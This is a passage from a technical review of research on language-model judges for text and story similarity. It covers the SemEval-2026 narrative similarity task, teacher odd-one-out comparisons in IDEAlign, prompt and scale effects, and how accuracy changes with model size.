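| Seven worked examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
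| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Thinking mode | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Thinking mode raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points at every model size and roughly doubled the computation. It also raised the largest model's order consistency from 83% to 91%. Seven worked examples raised accuracy by only about 4 points and required far more computation than thinking mode, because the model must reread them all for each new pair.

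I would not expect

 the whole gain to carry over to similarity choices, because it was so uneven. For the largest model, thinking mode added 19 points on maths and coding questions and almost as much on deliberately difficult chat questions, but only 1 point on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety. A judge can use written reasoning to solve a maths problem and then check both answers against its solution. A similarity choice has no such solution to work out.

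On safety, the same model was 95% accurate with the rubric and 88% accurate in thinking mode. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the judge to apply a detailed policy, such as what makes a good refusal. Choosing the more similar text is a comparable task when researchers have defined similarity in advance, as the SemEval organisers did, so a clear definition might help more than reasoning does. The study doesn't test this. Rubrics don't help every model, and the smallest model's accuracy on safety fell from 48% to 44% with one. That model also stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions with every prompt, so some judges may be too weak for any change of wording to help.

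### Which aspects to name

The largest reported benefit of asking a more specific question about similarity is in *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (Hossain, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o's agreement with people was about 80% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.30 to 0.54, when the prompt named an aspect than when it asked about overall similarity. The study measures how similar documents are, not which of two is closer to a reference text. Part of the gain may also come from people answering more consistently when the question is more specific.

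Naming the aspects to compare can change which candidate is the right answer, as well as make that answer easier to find. The GPT-5 judge in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories on aspects such as plot, themes and characters, but the SemEval definition doesn't list characters as a separate aspect. If one candidate shares the reference story's kind of hero and the other shares its ending, the two sets of aspects could lead to different choices.

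Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each aspect. The SemEval annotators offer little guidance, because they barely agreed on which aspects had mattered to their choices. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for theme, 0.07 for the course of action and 0.11 for the outcome.

COGNAC learned the weights from data. Erana and colleagues first had a model vote several times on each triplet, and used the aspects only when the votes were split. One version of their second stage scored theme, course of action and outcome, and combined the scores using the learned weights. FactUEP started with the aspects instead, and asked the model to reconsider when the two candidates' scores were close. On the 74 test triplets that had needed a third annotator, FactUEP got 53 right and COGNAC got 50, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

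A poor choice of aspects can limit a system's accuracy. COGNAC also tried comparing stories by Vladimir Propp's functions, the stock events he identified in Russian folktales, such as the hero's departure or the villain's defeat. No version scored above 63%, and the team concluded that the functions were a poor fit for these plot summaries.

In the separate track for embeddings, COGNAC got its best result, 72%, by embedding a description of each story's course of action rather than the full story or another aspect. Annotators had ticked theme far more often than course of action, but even an aspect that matters to people may not help much in choosing between two candidates that both share it.

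### Scoring candidates separately

A judge that scores candidates one at a time can also make errors because of the numbers on the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges that scored texts for quality. The researchers reversed the usual five-point scale, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 to a text it had scored 4, so subtracting the reversed score from 6 should give the original score.

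Judges sometimes change their scores even when the prompt stays the same, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original prompt twice. On SummEval, a collection of article summaries, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time with the original scale and 80.8% of the time with the reversed one. For the proprietary model GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The two models were almost equally consistent with the reversed scale, but reversing it lowered Gemma's consistency by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

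The reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the most agreement when scoring coherence or relevance, and the least when scoring whether a summary was consistent with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a text against something external. A judge scoring similarity also has a second text, but still has to decide which resemblances matter, so it is hard to guess how much a reversal would affect such scores.

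A judge's bias towards high numbers may raise both candidates' scores, but this changes which one wins only if the scores rise unevenly or end up tied. On the three benchmarks where Kim and colleagues used the scores to pick the better of two answers, averaging the normal and reversed scales improved accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, by at most 3.3 points.

Some of that improvement may come from scoring each answer twice. Averaging also produces half-points, which break some ties. Kim and colleagues compared the mixed average with using the normal scale twice and using the reversed scale twice, giving half credit for ties. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points better than using the normal scale twice but only 0.2 points better than using the reversed scale twice.

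Kim and colleagues did not have judges compare two texts side by side, so their results don't show whether choosing between them is more accurate than scoring. *IDEAlign* made a related comparison for similarity judgments and found that scoring did worse than picking the odd one out.

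## Tests against human similarity choices

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it triplets of texts that people have already judged. SemEval-2026 Task 4 did this with plot summaries. Its organisers, Hatzel and colleagues, describe their dataset as the first large public one for narrative similarity in fiction. Most earlier datasets inferred similarity from outside information, such as lists of film remakes. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) had teachers compare written comments on school work, but asked them to pick the odd one out of three rather than the closer of two to a reference.

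### How the organisers built the triplets

The SemEval stories are four- to eight-sentence plot summaries from English Wikipedia. The organisers left out longer summaries because annotators would need too much time to understand them, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove texts that gave only a premise. They kept summaries that stop before the ending, because many short summaries do. This probably makes some triplets harder, because the outcome is one of the three things annotators compare.

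Two stories picked at random usually have almost nothing in common, so most random triplets would offer a choice between two unrelated candidates. The organisers therefore picked only the reference story at random. They found candidates for it with *story-emb*, an embedding model that they had built for stories by retraining a general model called e5. Since story-emb probably still reacts to surface features as e5 does, they subtracted part of e5's similarity from story-emb's:

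$$\text{sim}_{\text{story}}(a, b) - \beta\,\text{sim}_{\text{sentence}}(a, b)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ mostly to 1.5 or 2. One candidate was the story that scored highest for that reference, and the other came from the 98th or 99th percentile. By this measure, both candidates resemble the reference more than nearly all other stories do, so the similarity gap between them tends to be small.

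The value of $\alpha$ may affect how often annotators agree. With a larger $\alpha$, the correction matters only for pairs that e5 rates as extremely similar. In early samples of about 20 triplets each, annotators agreed 68% of the time when $\alpha$ was 2 and 52% when it was 5, though the samples are too small to show much. The organisers suspect that similar people and things in the stories made the choices harder.

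Before paying anyone to annotate, they applied the filter described in the previous section, which removed every triplet on which two commercial models agreed.

Twelve annotators with long experience of such work then made the similarity choices. At least two of them answered each of 1,237 triplets. They disagreed on 406, and a third annotator settled 208 of those. The released data excludes the other 198. Its 1,039 triplets consist of 39 samples, 200 for development, and two test sets of 400, one for the main track and one for the embeddings track.

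Krippendorff's alpha for the choices was 0.33, which is low. Two competing teams had people answer some of the triplets again and found similar agreement, 0.31 on 39 triplets and 0.32 on 50. The low agreement therefore seems to come from the task and the choice of triplets rather than careless annotators.

Leaving out the 198 unsettled triplets made the test a little easier. Annotators disagreed on 33% of all the triplets they saw, but on only 18.5% of those in the main test set. If the test had kept the original share of disputed triplets, the average score would be about one point lower, assuming the omitted triplets are like the disputed ones in the test.

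### What the filter does to the scores

The filter has a much larger effect, because judges get no credit for the triplets it removed, many of which were probably easy. In the pilot, which had no filter, language models did very well and people outperformed them only slightly.

How far the filter lowers a judge's score depends on how many triplets it removed. If the two models disagreed on a share $d$ of all triplets, the judge's accuracy without the filter would be

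$$a_{\text{all}} = d\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1 - d)\,a_{\text{removed}}$$

Suppose $d$, the filtered triplets' share of all triplets, is 20%, and a judge that scores 78% on the filtered triplets is right on 95% of the others. (The 20% and the 95% are invented for illustration.) The judge's accuracy on all triplets would be 0.2 × 78% + 0.8 × 95%, or about 92%. A judge that scores 78% on the SemEval test may therefore get fewer than one in five ordinary triplets wrong.

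But the filter also removed the triplets that both models got wrong. If a setting or name shared by two of the texts misled both models in the same way, the triplet is not in the test. So the test leaves out some of the mistakes that language models are most likely to have in common, which a researcher can't find by comparing one judge with another.

Selecting the candidates with story-emb may have put that model at a disadvantage too. In the embedding track it scored 63.25%, while e5, the model it was meant to improve on, scored 66.75%. The organisers attribute this to choosing triplets whose candidates story-emb rated as very similar to the reference. The difference is only 14 triplets out of 400, so it could also be due to chance.

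Triplets written by language models can have the opposite problem. The organisers released 1,900 of these as training material. They prompted a model to write one candidate that kept the reference story's events but changed the names and setting, and another that kept only a faint thematic link, so the first is usually much closer to the reference.

Kawada and Holyoak show how much easier synthetic triplets are than human-labelled ones. They combined five simple similarity measures, with most of the weight on word overlap and on whether matching fifths of the two stories had similar embeddings. After they tuned the weights on synthetic triplets, the combination was right on 99.5% of the 200 synthetic triplets they had set aside and on 60.5% of the human-labelled test set. Near-perfect accuracy on triplets written by a model is therefore weak evidence that a method will agree with people.

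### Scores on the 400 test triplets

Forty-four teams entered the main track, and 14 of them scored above 70%. The table lists some of the results.

| System | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Jaccard coefficient | 56.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple prompt | 67% |
| CuriosAI | Distance between embeddings | 73.5% |
| AI-Monitors | Vote of two prompted models and an embedding model | 75% |
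| FactUEP | Scores for each aspect, with a second look at close cases | 75.75% |
| COGNAC | Repeated votes, then aspects for the hard cases | 78% |
| Top 20 systems together | Majority vote | 79.25% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right on 43 more triplets than word overlap, and COGNAC was right on 44 more than GPT-4o-mini. CuriosAI came eighth with embeddings alone, ahead of many teams that prompted language models. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Kudelya, Alshawi and Shirnin, 2026) describes a new architecture meant to disentangle narrative similarity, which scored 57.25%, only one point above word overlap.

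The majority vote of the top 20 systems beat COGNAC by only five triplets. Those systems matched 72% of the labels on average, so their majority vote would match about 98% if their errors were unrelated. The systems must miss many of the same triplets, either because they share weaknesses or because some labels are wrong or arbitrary.

The best score in the embedding track was 72%. This is 6 points below the best score in the main track according to Hatzel and colleagues' results, although they describe the gap as about 10 points. Of the 25 teams that entered both tracks, 20 scored lower in the embedding track. The organisers compare this to search engines, where models that process a query and a document together almost always beat models that embed them separately. However, the two tracks used different triplets, so part of the gap could be because the main track's set was slightly easier.

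Embedding systems may also get some of their accuracy from genre. Across systems, accuracy on the triplets had a correlation of 0.67 with how often a story's nearest neighbours in the embeddings shared its genre. Genre can be a useful cue because stories of the same genre often have similar plots, but it could mislead a system when the candidate with the closer plot belongs to a different genre from the reference.

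Safety filters stopped some commercial judges from answering. Two teams reported trouble with the filters, and one participant told the organisers that Gemini had blocked a triplet whose summaries were about same-sex relationships but described no sexual acts. The organisers think the likely cause was a summary that gives its protagonist's age as 16. Anyone who uses such a judge to label stories has to decide how to handle the missing answers, which may be concentrated in particular subjects.

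The competition's papers came out in July 2026, so the results don't cover models released since then. Newer models may well do better, but the estimated label ceiling of 89% limits what a higher score could mean. The test labels are also public now, so a model trained on them could score well by memorising them. To make this easier to detect, the organisers added canary strings to the files. These are unique codes that a model could reproduce only if it had been trained on the data.

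### COGNAC's two stages

Erana and colleagues designed COGNAC to spend more effort on the triplets that split its own model's votes, where a second stage compares the stories aspect by aspect. One might expect the extra stage to help most on the triplets that people also found hard. The published counts suggest otherwise. The next table splits the test set according to whether the first two annotators agreed. (The percentages in the middle column for the three named systems are calculated here from their total scores and their scores on the disputed triplets.)

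| System | First two annotators agreed (326 triplets) | Needed a third annotator (74 triplets) |
|---|---|---|
| COGNAC | 80.4% | 67.6% |
| FactUEP | 76.7% | 71.6% |
| AI-Monitors | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Average of all systems | 68.0% | 60.0% |

COGNAC's lead comes entirely from triplets on which the annotators agreed. Annotators can agree on a triplet even when a model's votes are split. On the 74 triplets where annotators disagreed, the differences amount to two or three answers.

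The small sample may also explain why the team Mendel292 scored only 56.5% overall but equalled COGNAC on the disputed triplets. The organisers say they have no convincing explanation. The margin of error on 74 triplets is about 11 points, and among 44 teams, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

### Triplets that most systems get wrong

Less reliable labels could explain most of the average drop on disputed triplets, as calculated earlier. The organisers reread the triplets that most systems got wrong to check for annotator mistakes. They found these triplets highly ambiguous but saw no clear errors.

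In the reference story of one of these triplets, a tribe in Borneo captures two tourists and kills one, and their guide rescues the other. Candidate A is about a witch's curse that drives women to suicide, and a hero who goes down to hell to have it lifted. In candidate B, ivory hunters force an East African tribe to work for them until Tarzan calls a herd of elephants to stop them. The label is A, but only eight systems chose it. The others may have chosen B for its jungle and tribe, although the guidelines tell annotators to ignore concrete settings like these. But B also has villains and a rescuer, so it is hard to call it a wrong answer.

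The CuriosAI team blamed its system's errors on ambiguous labels and misleading word overlap. In related work on analogies between stories, De Giorgis, van Harmelen and Ilievski (2026) note that language models' performance depends on how similar the stories are on the surface and on the format of the prompt.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) go further in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, arguing that different readings of a story can be equally valid, so a test with one right answer per triplet misrepresents the task. This is convincing for triplets like the one with Tarzan but less so for the whole test set, because the first two annotators agreed on more than four-fifths of the triplets and systems did better on those. One remedy is to have readers rate their confidence in each similarity choice, as in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell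 The Same Stories?*, where the lowest rating is for candidates that are equally close.

Where people disagree this much, a language model can match the labels better than another person does. Erana and colleagues had new annotators answer the 39 sample triplets and, according to the organisers, found that language models agreed with the official labels more often than the new annotators did. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier estimate that a new annotator would match only about 72% of the test labels.

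### Teachers pick the odd one out

*IDEAlign* is about shorter and more specialised texts. Nam and colleagues wanted to know whether language models notice the same things in school work as teachers do, which required a way of telling whether two comments express the same ideas in different words. They collected two kinds of comment, each about 140 words long on average:

- Eleven maths teachers, along with ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described what pupils in four lesson transcripts seemed to understand.
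- Thirty-two English teachers and four language models gave feedback on 18 student essays.

Other experts then looked at the comments in threes and picked the one that differed most in content. Ten maths educators gave 640 answers and seven English teachers gave 458. For the essays, "content" meant what the comment asked the student to change, and the instructions were to ignore tone and style. The researchers had developed these criteria with teachers.

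They compared the experts' answers with 36 automatic measures, including word overlap, embeddings, topic models (which represent a text by the mix of subjects in it) and two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge answered the same odd-one-out question five times per triplet, and the shares of its votes served as probabilities. To measure how far these probabilities $q_i$ were from the shares of experts $p_i$ who picked each comment, the researchers used the Hellinger distance:

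$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The table gives the average distance for some of the measures; lower is better.

| Measure | Maths comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
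| Embeddings (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

When all the experts pick the same comment, the distance is $\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{q}}$, where $q$ is the probability that the measure gives to that comment. Guessing sets $q$ to one-third, which gives 0.650. This is exactly the figure for guessing on the maths comments, with no measurable variation between triplets, so the expert answers to each maths triplet must all have been the same, probably because only one expert saw it. GPT-4.1's distance of 0.541 is what a judge would get by giving the expert's choice a probability of 50% every time. BERTopic's distance corresponds to about 38%.

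The judge is therefore clearly better than guessing but far from reproducing the experts' choices. Nam and colleagues put its advantage over the other measures at 11% for maths and 18% for essays. Calculated from the distances in the table, its advantage over the best alternative in each column works out to roughly 13% and 17%.

### Is the comparison fair to embeddings?

Only the judges could answer the odd-one-out question directly. The other measures give a similarity score for each pair of comments, and the researchers had to convert these scores into probabilities. Their formula makes the probability that A is the odd one out equal to

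$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{\text{sim}(B, C)}{\text{sim}(A, B) + \text{sim}(A, C) + \text{sim}(B, C)}$$

Suppose an embedding model gives A and B a similarity of 0.90, and gives the other two pairs 0.80. C is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 36% (0.90/2.50). When a model's similarities are this close together, its Hellinger distance will be close to that of a guess, even if it always ranks the pairs correctly. The figures for embeddings may therefore reflect the conversion more than the embeddings themselves.

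In the paper's appendix, one kind of statistical post-processing improved the embedding model SimCSE's score on the essay feedback from 0.485 to 0.415. GPT-4.1, the judge, still did better at 0.374, but its advantage shrank to about 10%, and with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.029 the remaining difference could be due to chance. Another kind of post-processing made most embeddings worse, so a researcher would have to know in advance which kind to use.

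The judge's lead on the essays also depends on its temperature and prompt. A higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, raised GPT-4.1's distance from 0.374 to 0.444. Adding background information to the prompt raised it to 0.455, slightly worse than word overlap. On the maths comments, neither change shifted the distance by more than 0.003.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score the similarity of each pair instead of picking the odd one out. Its distance rose from 0.541 to 0.624 for maths and from 0.374 to 0.452 for essays, which removed most of its advantage. They took this as a reason to prefer the odd-one-out question. But they converted the scores to probabilities with the same formula they used for the embeddings, and the formula may account for part of the increase. For example, scores of 7, 4 and 4 would give the obvious odd one out a probability of only 47%.

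### Easy triplets, hard triplets and writing style

Experts rated each triplet's difficulty, and the judges did much better on those the experts found easy. In the main text, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority answer on 70.6% of the easy maths triplets and 44.1% of the hard ones, while the appendix lists 73.4% and 35.0%. For the essays, its accuracy was 69.6% on easy triplets and 25.0% on hard ones, where guessing would give about 33%. The standard errors in the appendix imply only about 20 hard essay triplets, so the judge was probably no worse than guessing on these, but there is no sign that it was better.

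GPT-4.1's Hellinger distance on the hard essay triplets was 0.56, worse than the ada embeddings' 0.46. The embeddings probably scored better because their probabilities were close to even. This measure penalizes a confident wrong answer more than an even spread of probabilities, and GPT-4.1 seems to have stayed fairly confident on triplets where it was often wrong.

To test whether style skewed the automatic measures, Nam and colleagues took the two maths comments with the lowest average similarity and rewrote both more formally. The pair's similarity scores from five embedding models rose by between 17% and 82%. GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%.

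That suggests that judges are less affected by style, but the test used only one pair of comments. The researchers chose them for their low similarity, so the embedding scores had plenty of room to rise. The rewriting also changed the content a little. One original comment explains that the number the pupils are counting is the exponent, and the formal version leaves this out. Because the test measured changes in scores, it doesn't show how often a change of style would reverse a choice.

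### Sorting texts for human review

A judge that is often wrong on single triplets can still be useful when researchers combine many of its answers. Nam and colleagues counted how often experts picked each comment as the odd one out, and treated the quarter of comments picked most often as outliers. They then checked how many of these outliers were also in the quarter that the judge picked most often.

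| Judge | Maths outliers found | Essay outliers found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 71% |

Picking a quarter of the comments at random would find about 25% of the outliers. The judges did far better, partly because each comment appears in several triplets, so some of their errors cancel out. The judges also ranked pairs of annotators by how similar their comments were, and these rankings correlated fairly well with the experts' rankings (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

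Nam and colleagues therefore recommend using judges to decide what experts should look at first, not to replace the experts. Even then, a teacher reviewing the essays who read only the comments that GPT-4.1 flagged would miss more than a third of the ones that experts considered unusual.

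## Comparisons across model sizes

The results so far don't clearly show how much a judge's size matters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the SemEval systems differ in their prompts, voting and training as well as their models.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. The closest they can get is a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes. The Qwen 2.5 family, for example, includes models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A family is still an imperfect control, because developers sometimes train their smallest models to imitate a larger one. Models from different families differ in training data and methods, so if a 14-billion-parameter model from one developer beats a 7-billion-parameter model from another, the extra parameters may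 not be the reason.

### Prompted answers and internal representations

Linhardt and colleagues directly tested how model size affects similarity choices, though with single words rather than texts. They used 32 open-weight models from six families, and 15 of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training to follow requests.

The researchers asked each of these 15 models which of two words was closer in meaning to the reference word, and averaged three runs with the candidates in random order. They also used the embeddings from each layer of each model to choose between the same words.

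The prompted answers were much more accurate in larger models. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the largest, accuracy was 44%, 57%, 70% and 79%. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 83% at 9 billion. With 2,539 triplets, the margin of error is at most 2 points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance. Badly formatted answers, which count as errors, explain little of the difference. Excluding them would raise the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only to about 46%, which is still no better than guessing.

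The embeddings hardly improved at all. In the best layer of each Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy was between 78% and 80% at every size. So the smallest model's embeddings already contain most of the information needed for the task, but that information doesn't reach its answers. (These figures are a little flattering, because the researchers used the human labels to find the best layer. Someone without labels wouldn't know which layer to use.)

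Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of a model's embeddings may be an approximate upper bound on the accuracy of its answers. But in their own tests, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was right 80% of the time, while embeddings from its best layer were only 71% accurate.

Instruction tuning affected the embeddings' scores much more than model size did. Before tuning, the best layers of the four Qwen 2.5 models scored 66% or 67%, and tuning added 11 to 14 points at every size.

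Models of similar size from different families can also perform very differently. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Minitron with 4 billion all scored between 67% and 70%. Phi-3.5-mini, which has just under 4 billion, scored 78%, about the same as the Qwen model with 7 billion. Almost every answer from the four OpenELM models, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters, was in the wrong format.

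Some of these gaps depend on the prompt. Phi-3.5-mini did well only when the prompt told it not to answer with the reference word or in a full sentence. Most models scored close to zero when given the short question that people had answered, because the program that read the models' answers accepted only single words.

The order of the candidate words also matters, mainly for the smaller Qwen models. In the original dataset, the word that most people chose comes first in 70% of the triplets. A judge that always picked the first word would therefore score 70% if the words were not shuffled, the same score that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got when they were shuffled.

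Larger models in this range still share some errors with smaller ones. On several triplets where people strongly agreed on one word, all but one of the prompted models chose the other. Size also didn't help the embeddings reflect how much closer one word was than the other. At every model size, the correlation between how clearly the embeddings favoured one word and how strongly people agreed was below 0.4.

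Comparing plot summaries takes more reading and judgment than comparing words, so accuracy on texts could keep rising with model size well beyond 9 billion parameters. None of the studies in this section tests this by comparing similarity choices from models of different sizes in the same family.

### A similarity test with 50 pairs

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language*, tested 37 models, including open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. In one of their eight tasks, the judge labels two short statements "similar" or "not similar". This task does not ask the judge to choose which of two texts is closer to a reference.

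The recommendation to use models with at least 32 billion parameters is based on all eight tasks together. Most of those tasks are about harmful or sensitive content, and only 50 of the 534 items are about similarity.

The similarity results include one comparison between models of the same size. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, did worse than the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because Prometheus 2 needed a different prompt and had not learned to give two-way verdicts.

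With the more detailed prompts, some larger models, including Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, Mistral-NeMo with 12 billion and the proprietary GPT-4o-mini, sometimes answered "somewhat similar" instead of using one of the two labels. That seems a reasonable description of many pairs of statements. A similarity choice avoids the problem because the judge only picks the text closer to the reference and doesn't have to decide how close counts as similar.

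Fifty pairs are too few to separate judges of different sizes unless the difference is large. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points. To reach the usual 5% threshold on McNemar's test, a larger judge would have to correct six of a smaller judge's errors and make no new ones, a gain of 12 points. The labels also come from a single annotator, so there is no way to estimate the highest accuracy that label noise would allow.

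### Where larger judges stop improving

Other tasks offer better comparisons of size. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a long report and decides whether it meets a criterion, such as mentioning a particular financial risk. The judge makes a yes-or-no decision about the quality of one text rather than choosing between two. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote the criteria and labelled the reports.

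The main measure of agreement with the experts is Macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. The score for "no" is calculated the same way.

For the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, Macro-F1 rose steeply at first and then slowly:

- 45.7 with 1 billion parameters
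- 66.2 with 3 billion
- 73.2 with 8 billion
- 75.4 with 70 billion
- 77.0 with 405 billion

Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters added 27.5 points, but going from there to 405 billion added fewer than 4. Label errors are unlikely to explain the smaller gain. No judge in the study scored above 80, even though agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.91) when two more experts relabelled some of the data.

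Wang and colleagues argue that better training can help more than extra parameters. On their overall score, moving from Llama 3.1 70B to the 405-billion-parameter version added 0.9 points, while moving to Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, added 3.4.

However, the overall score subtracts a penalty from Macro-F1 when a judge scores some models' reports more leniently than others'. On Macro-F1 alone, the larger model gained 1.6 points and the newer one 1.3, so the newer training improved agreement with experts about as much as a nearly sixfold increase in size. Most of the newer model's 3.4-point gain in overall score came from applying more even standards across models' reports.

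Further training can also make a judge worse. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 59.3, almost 14 points below the original. Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored 69.6, which is also below the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, so parameter count would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge among these models. Nvidia may have improved its models in other ways.

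A Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of which are used for each token, scored 75.5. This was level with Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters, and far above the Llama model with 3 billion. Because these models come from different families, the comparison can't establish whether total or active parameters predict accuracy better. Within Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, scored only 1.8 points more than the one with 30 billion.

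Letting a judge reason for longer can almost close the gap between model sizes. OpenAI sells GPT-5 in three sizes (full, mini and nano) but does not publish their parameter counts. With minimal reasoning, they scored 77.0, 73.8 and 63.2, respectively. At the next higher reasoning setting, they scored 78.1, 76.8 and 75.4, which reduced the gap between the largest and smallest from 13.8 points to 2.7.

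Research on judging which of two answers is better also finds the clearest gains among small models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same main prompt to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of 419 pairs of answers, accuracy was 46% for the smallest model, 62% for the next and 68% for the largest. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69% on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and fell from 78% to 77% on a third set, PandaLM.

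Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one up, using McNemar's test and correcting for multiple tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a significant gain, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Models may still improve beyond 4 billion parameters, because the tests never compared the 4-billion model directly with the 32-billion one, and two modest gains can each fail a test even when their sum is a real gain. These limits less easily explain the result on PandaLM, where the smallest judge did as well as the largest even though people agreed with one another much more than any judge agreed with them.

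### Size and difficulty

The paired-comparison model gives a reason why the effect of size varies so much between tests. Doubling a judge's sensitivity, as in the earlier example, raises accuracy by only 5 percentage points at a scaled gap of 0.2. At a gap of 1, it raises accuracy from 73% to 88%, and at a gap of 4, accuracy is at least 98% with or without the doubling. If larger judges are more sensitive, size should matter most for triplets of medium difficulty, and a test made up of very close or very easy triplets could fail to reveal a large difference between judges.

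In *SemBench*, Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty and model size together. Their test starts from a dictionary definition of one sense of a word. A language model writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense, then writes a new definition based only on the sentence. A separate embedding model checks whether the new definition is closer to the original or to the definition of another sense of the same word. For "bank", the two senses might be a river's edge and a financial company.

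Of the three definitions in the triplet, the language model writes the reference, and the embedding model judges which of the other two is closer to it. A better language model scores higher because its definitions are easier to match to the right sense.

To make easy items, Zubillaga and colleagues used the least similar of the word's other definitions as the wrong candidate. For hard items they used the most similar one. The benefit of size was larger on the hard items in all three families:

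- Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, gained 4.9 points on easy items and 7.8 on hard ones.
- Llama 3.1, from 8 to 70 billion, gained 4.3 and 7.1.
- Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion, gained 11.7 and 16.7.

Increasing model size reduced errors proportionally more on easy items than on hard ones. The largest Qwen3 model made 61% fewer errors than the smallest on easy items and 47% fewer on hard items, although the easy items had fewer errors to remove.

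The theory explains both patterns if size multiplies sensitivity by the same factor at every level of difficulty. The log-odds of a right answer should then grow by that factor too. For Qwen3, they grew by a factor of about 1.4 on easy, medium and hard items, and for Llama 3.1 by between 1.3 and 1.4. These factors are calculated here from the published accuracies, treating all items at one level as equally hard. Gemma 3 doesn't fit, since its factor was 1.7 on easy items and 2.5 on hard ones.

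The pattern is also less regular when the language model gets a real example sentence from the dictionary. In that version of the test, Llama 3.1 gained most on items of medium difficulty.

Almost all of Gemma's improvement came between 4 and 12 billion parameters. From 12 to 27 billion, its accuracy changed by less than a point at every level, well within the margin of error for 1,000 items.

When a model has seen little of a language, extra training in it may help as much as using a larger model. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 with additional training in Basque. On Basque words, Llama scored 59.8% with 8 billion parameters and 65.9% with 70 billion, while Latxa scored 63.4% and 73.6% at the same sizes. The smaller Latxa model scored 6 points lower than the original in English.

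### When the judge has a reference text

One advantage of a large model is its broader knowledge. A judge picking the correct answer to an accounting question will do better if it can work out the answer itself. If the judge is given a correct answer to compare against, it needs less knowledge of accounting, so a small judge might do nearly as well as a large one.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose the better of two answers, one correct and one incorrect. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with reference answers, and the other 40, on maths and reasoning, came from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of those models then served as judges.

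The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had been able to answer the question itself.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, own answer as reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (size unpublished) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
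| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 (34 billion) | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
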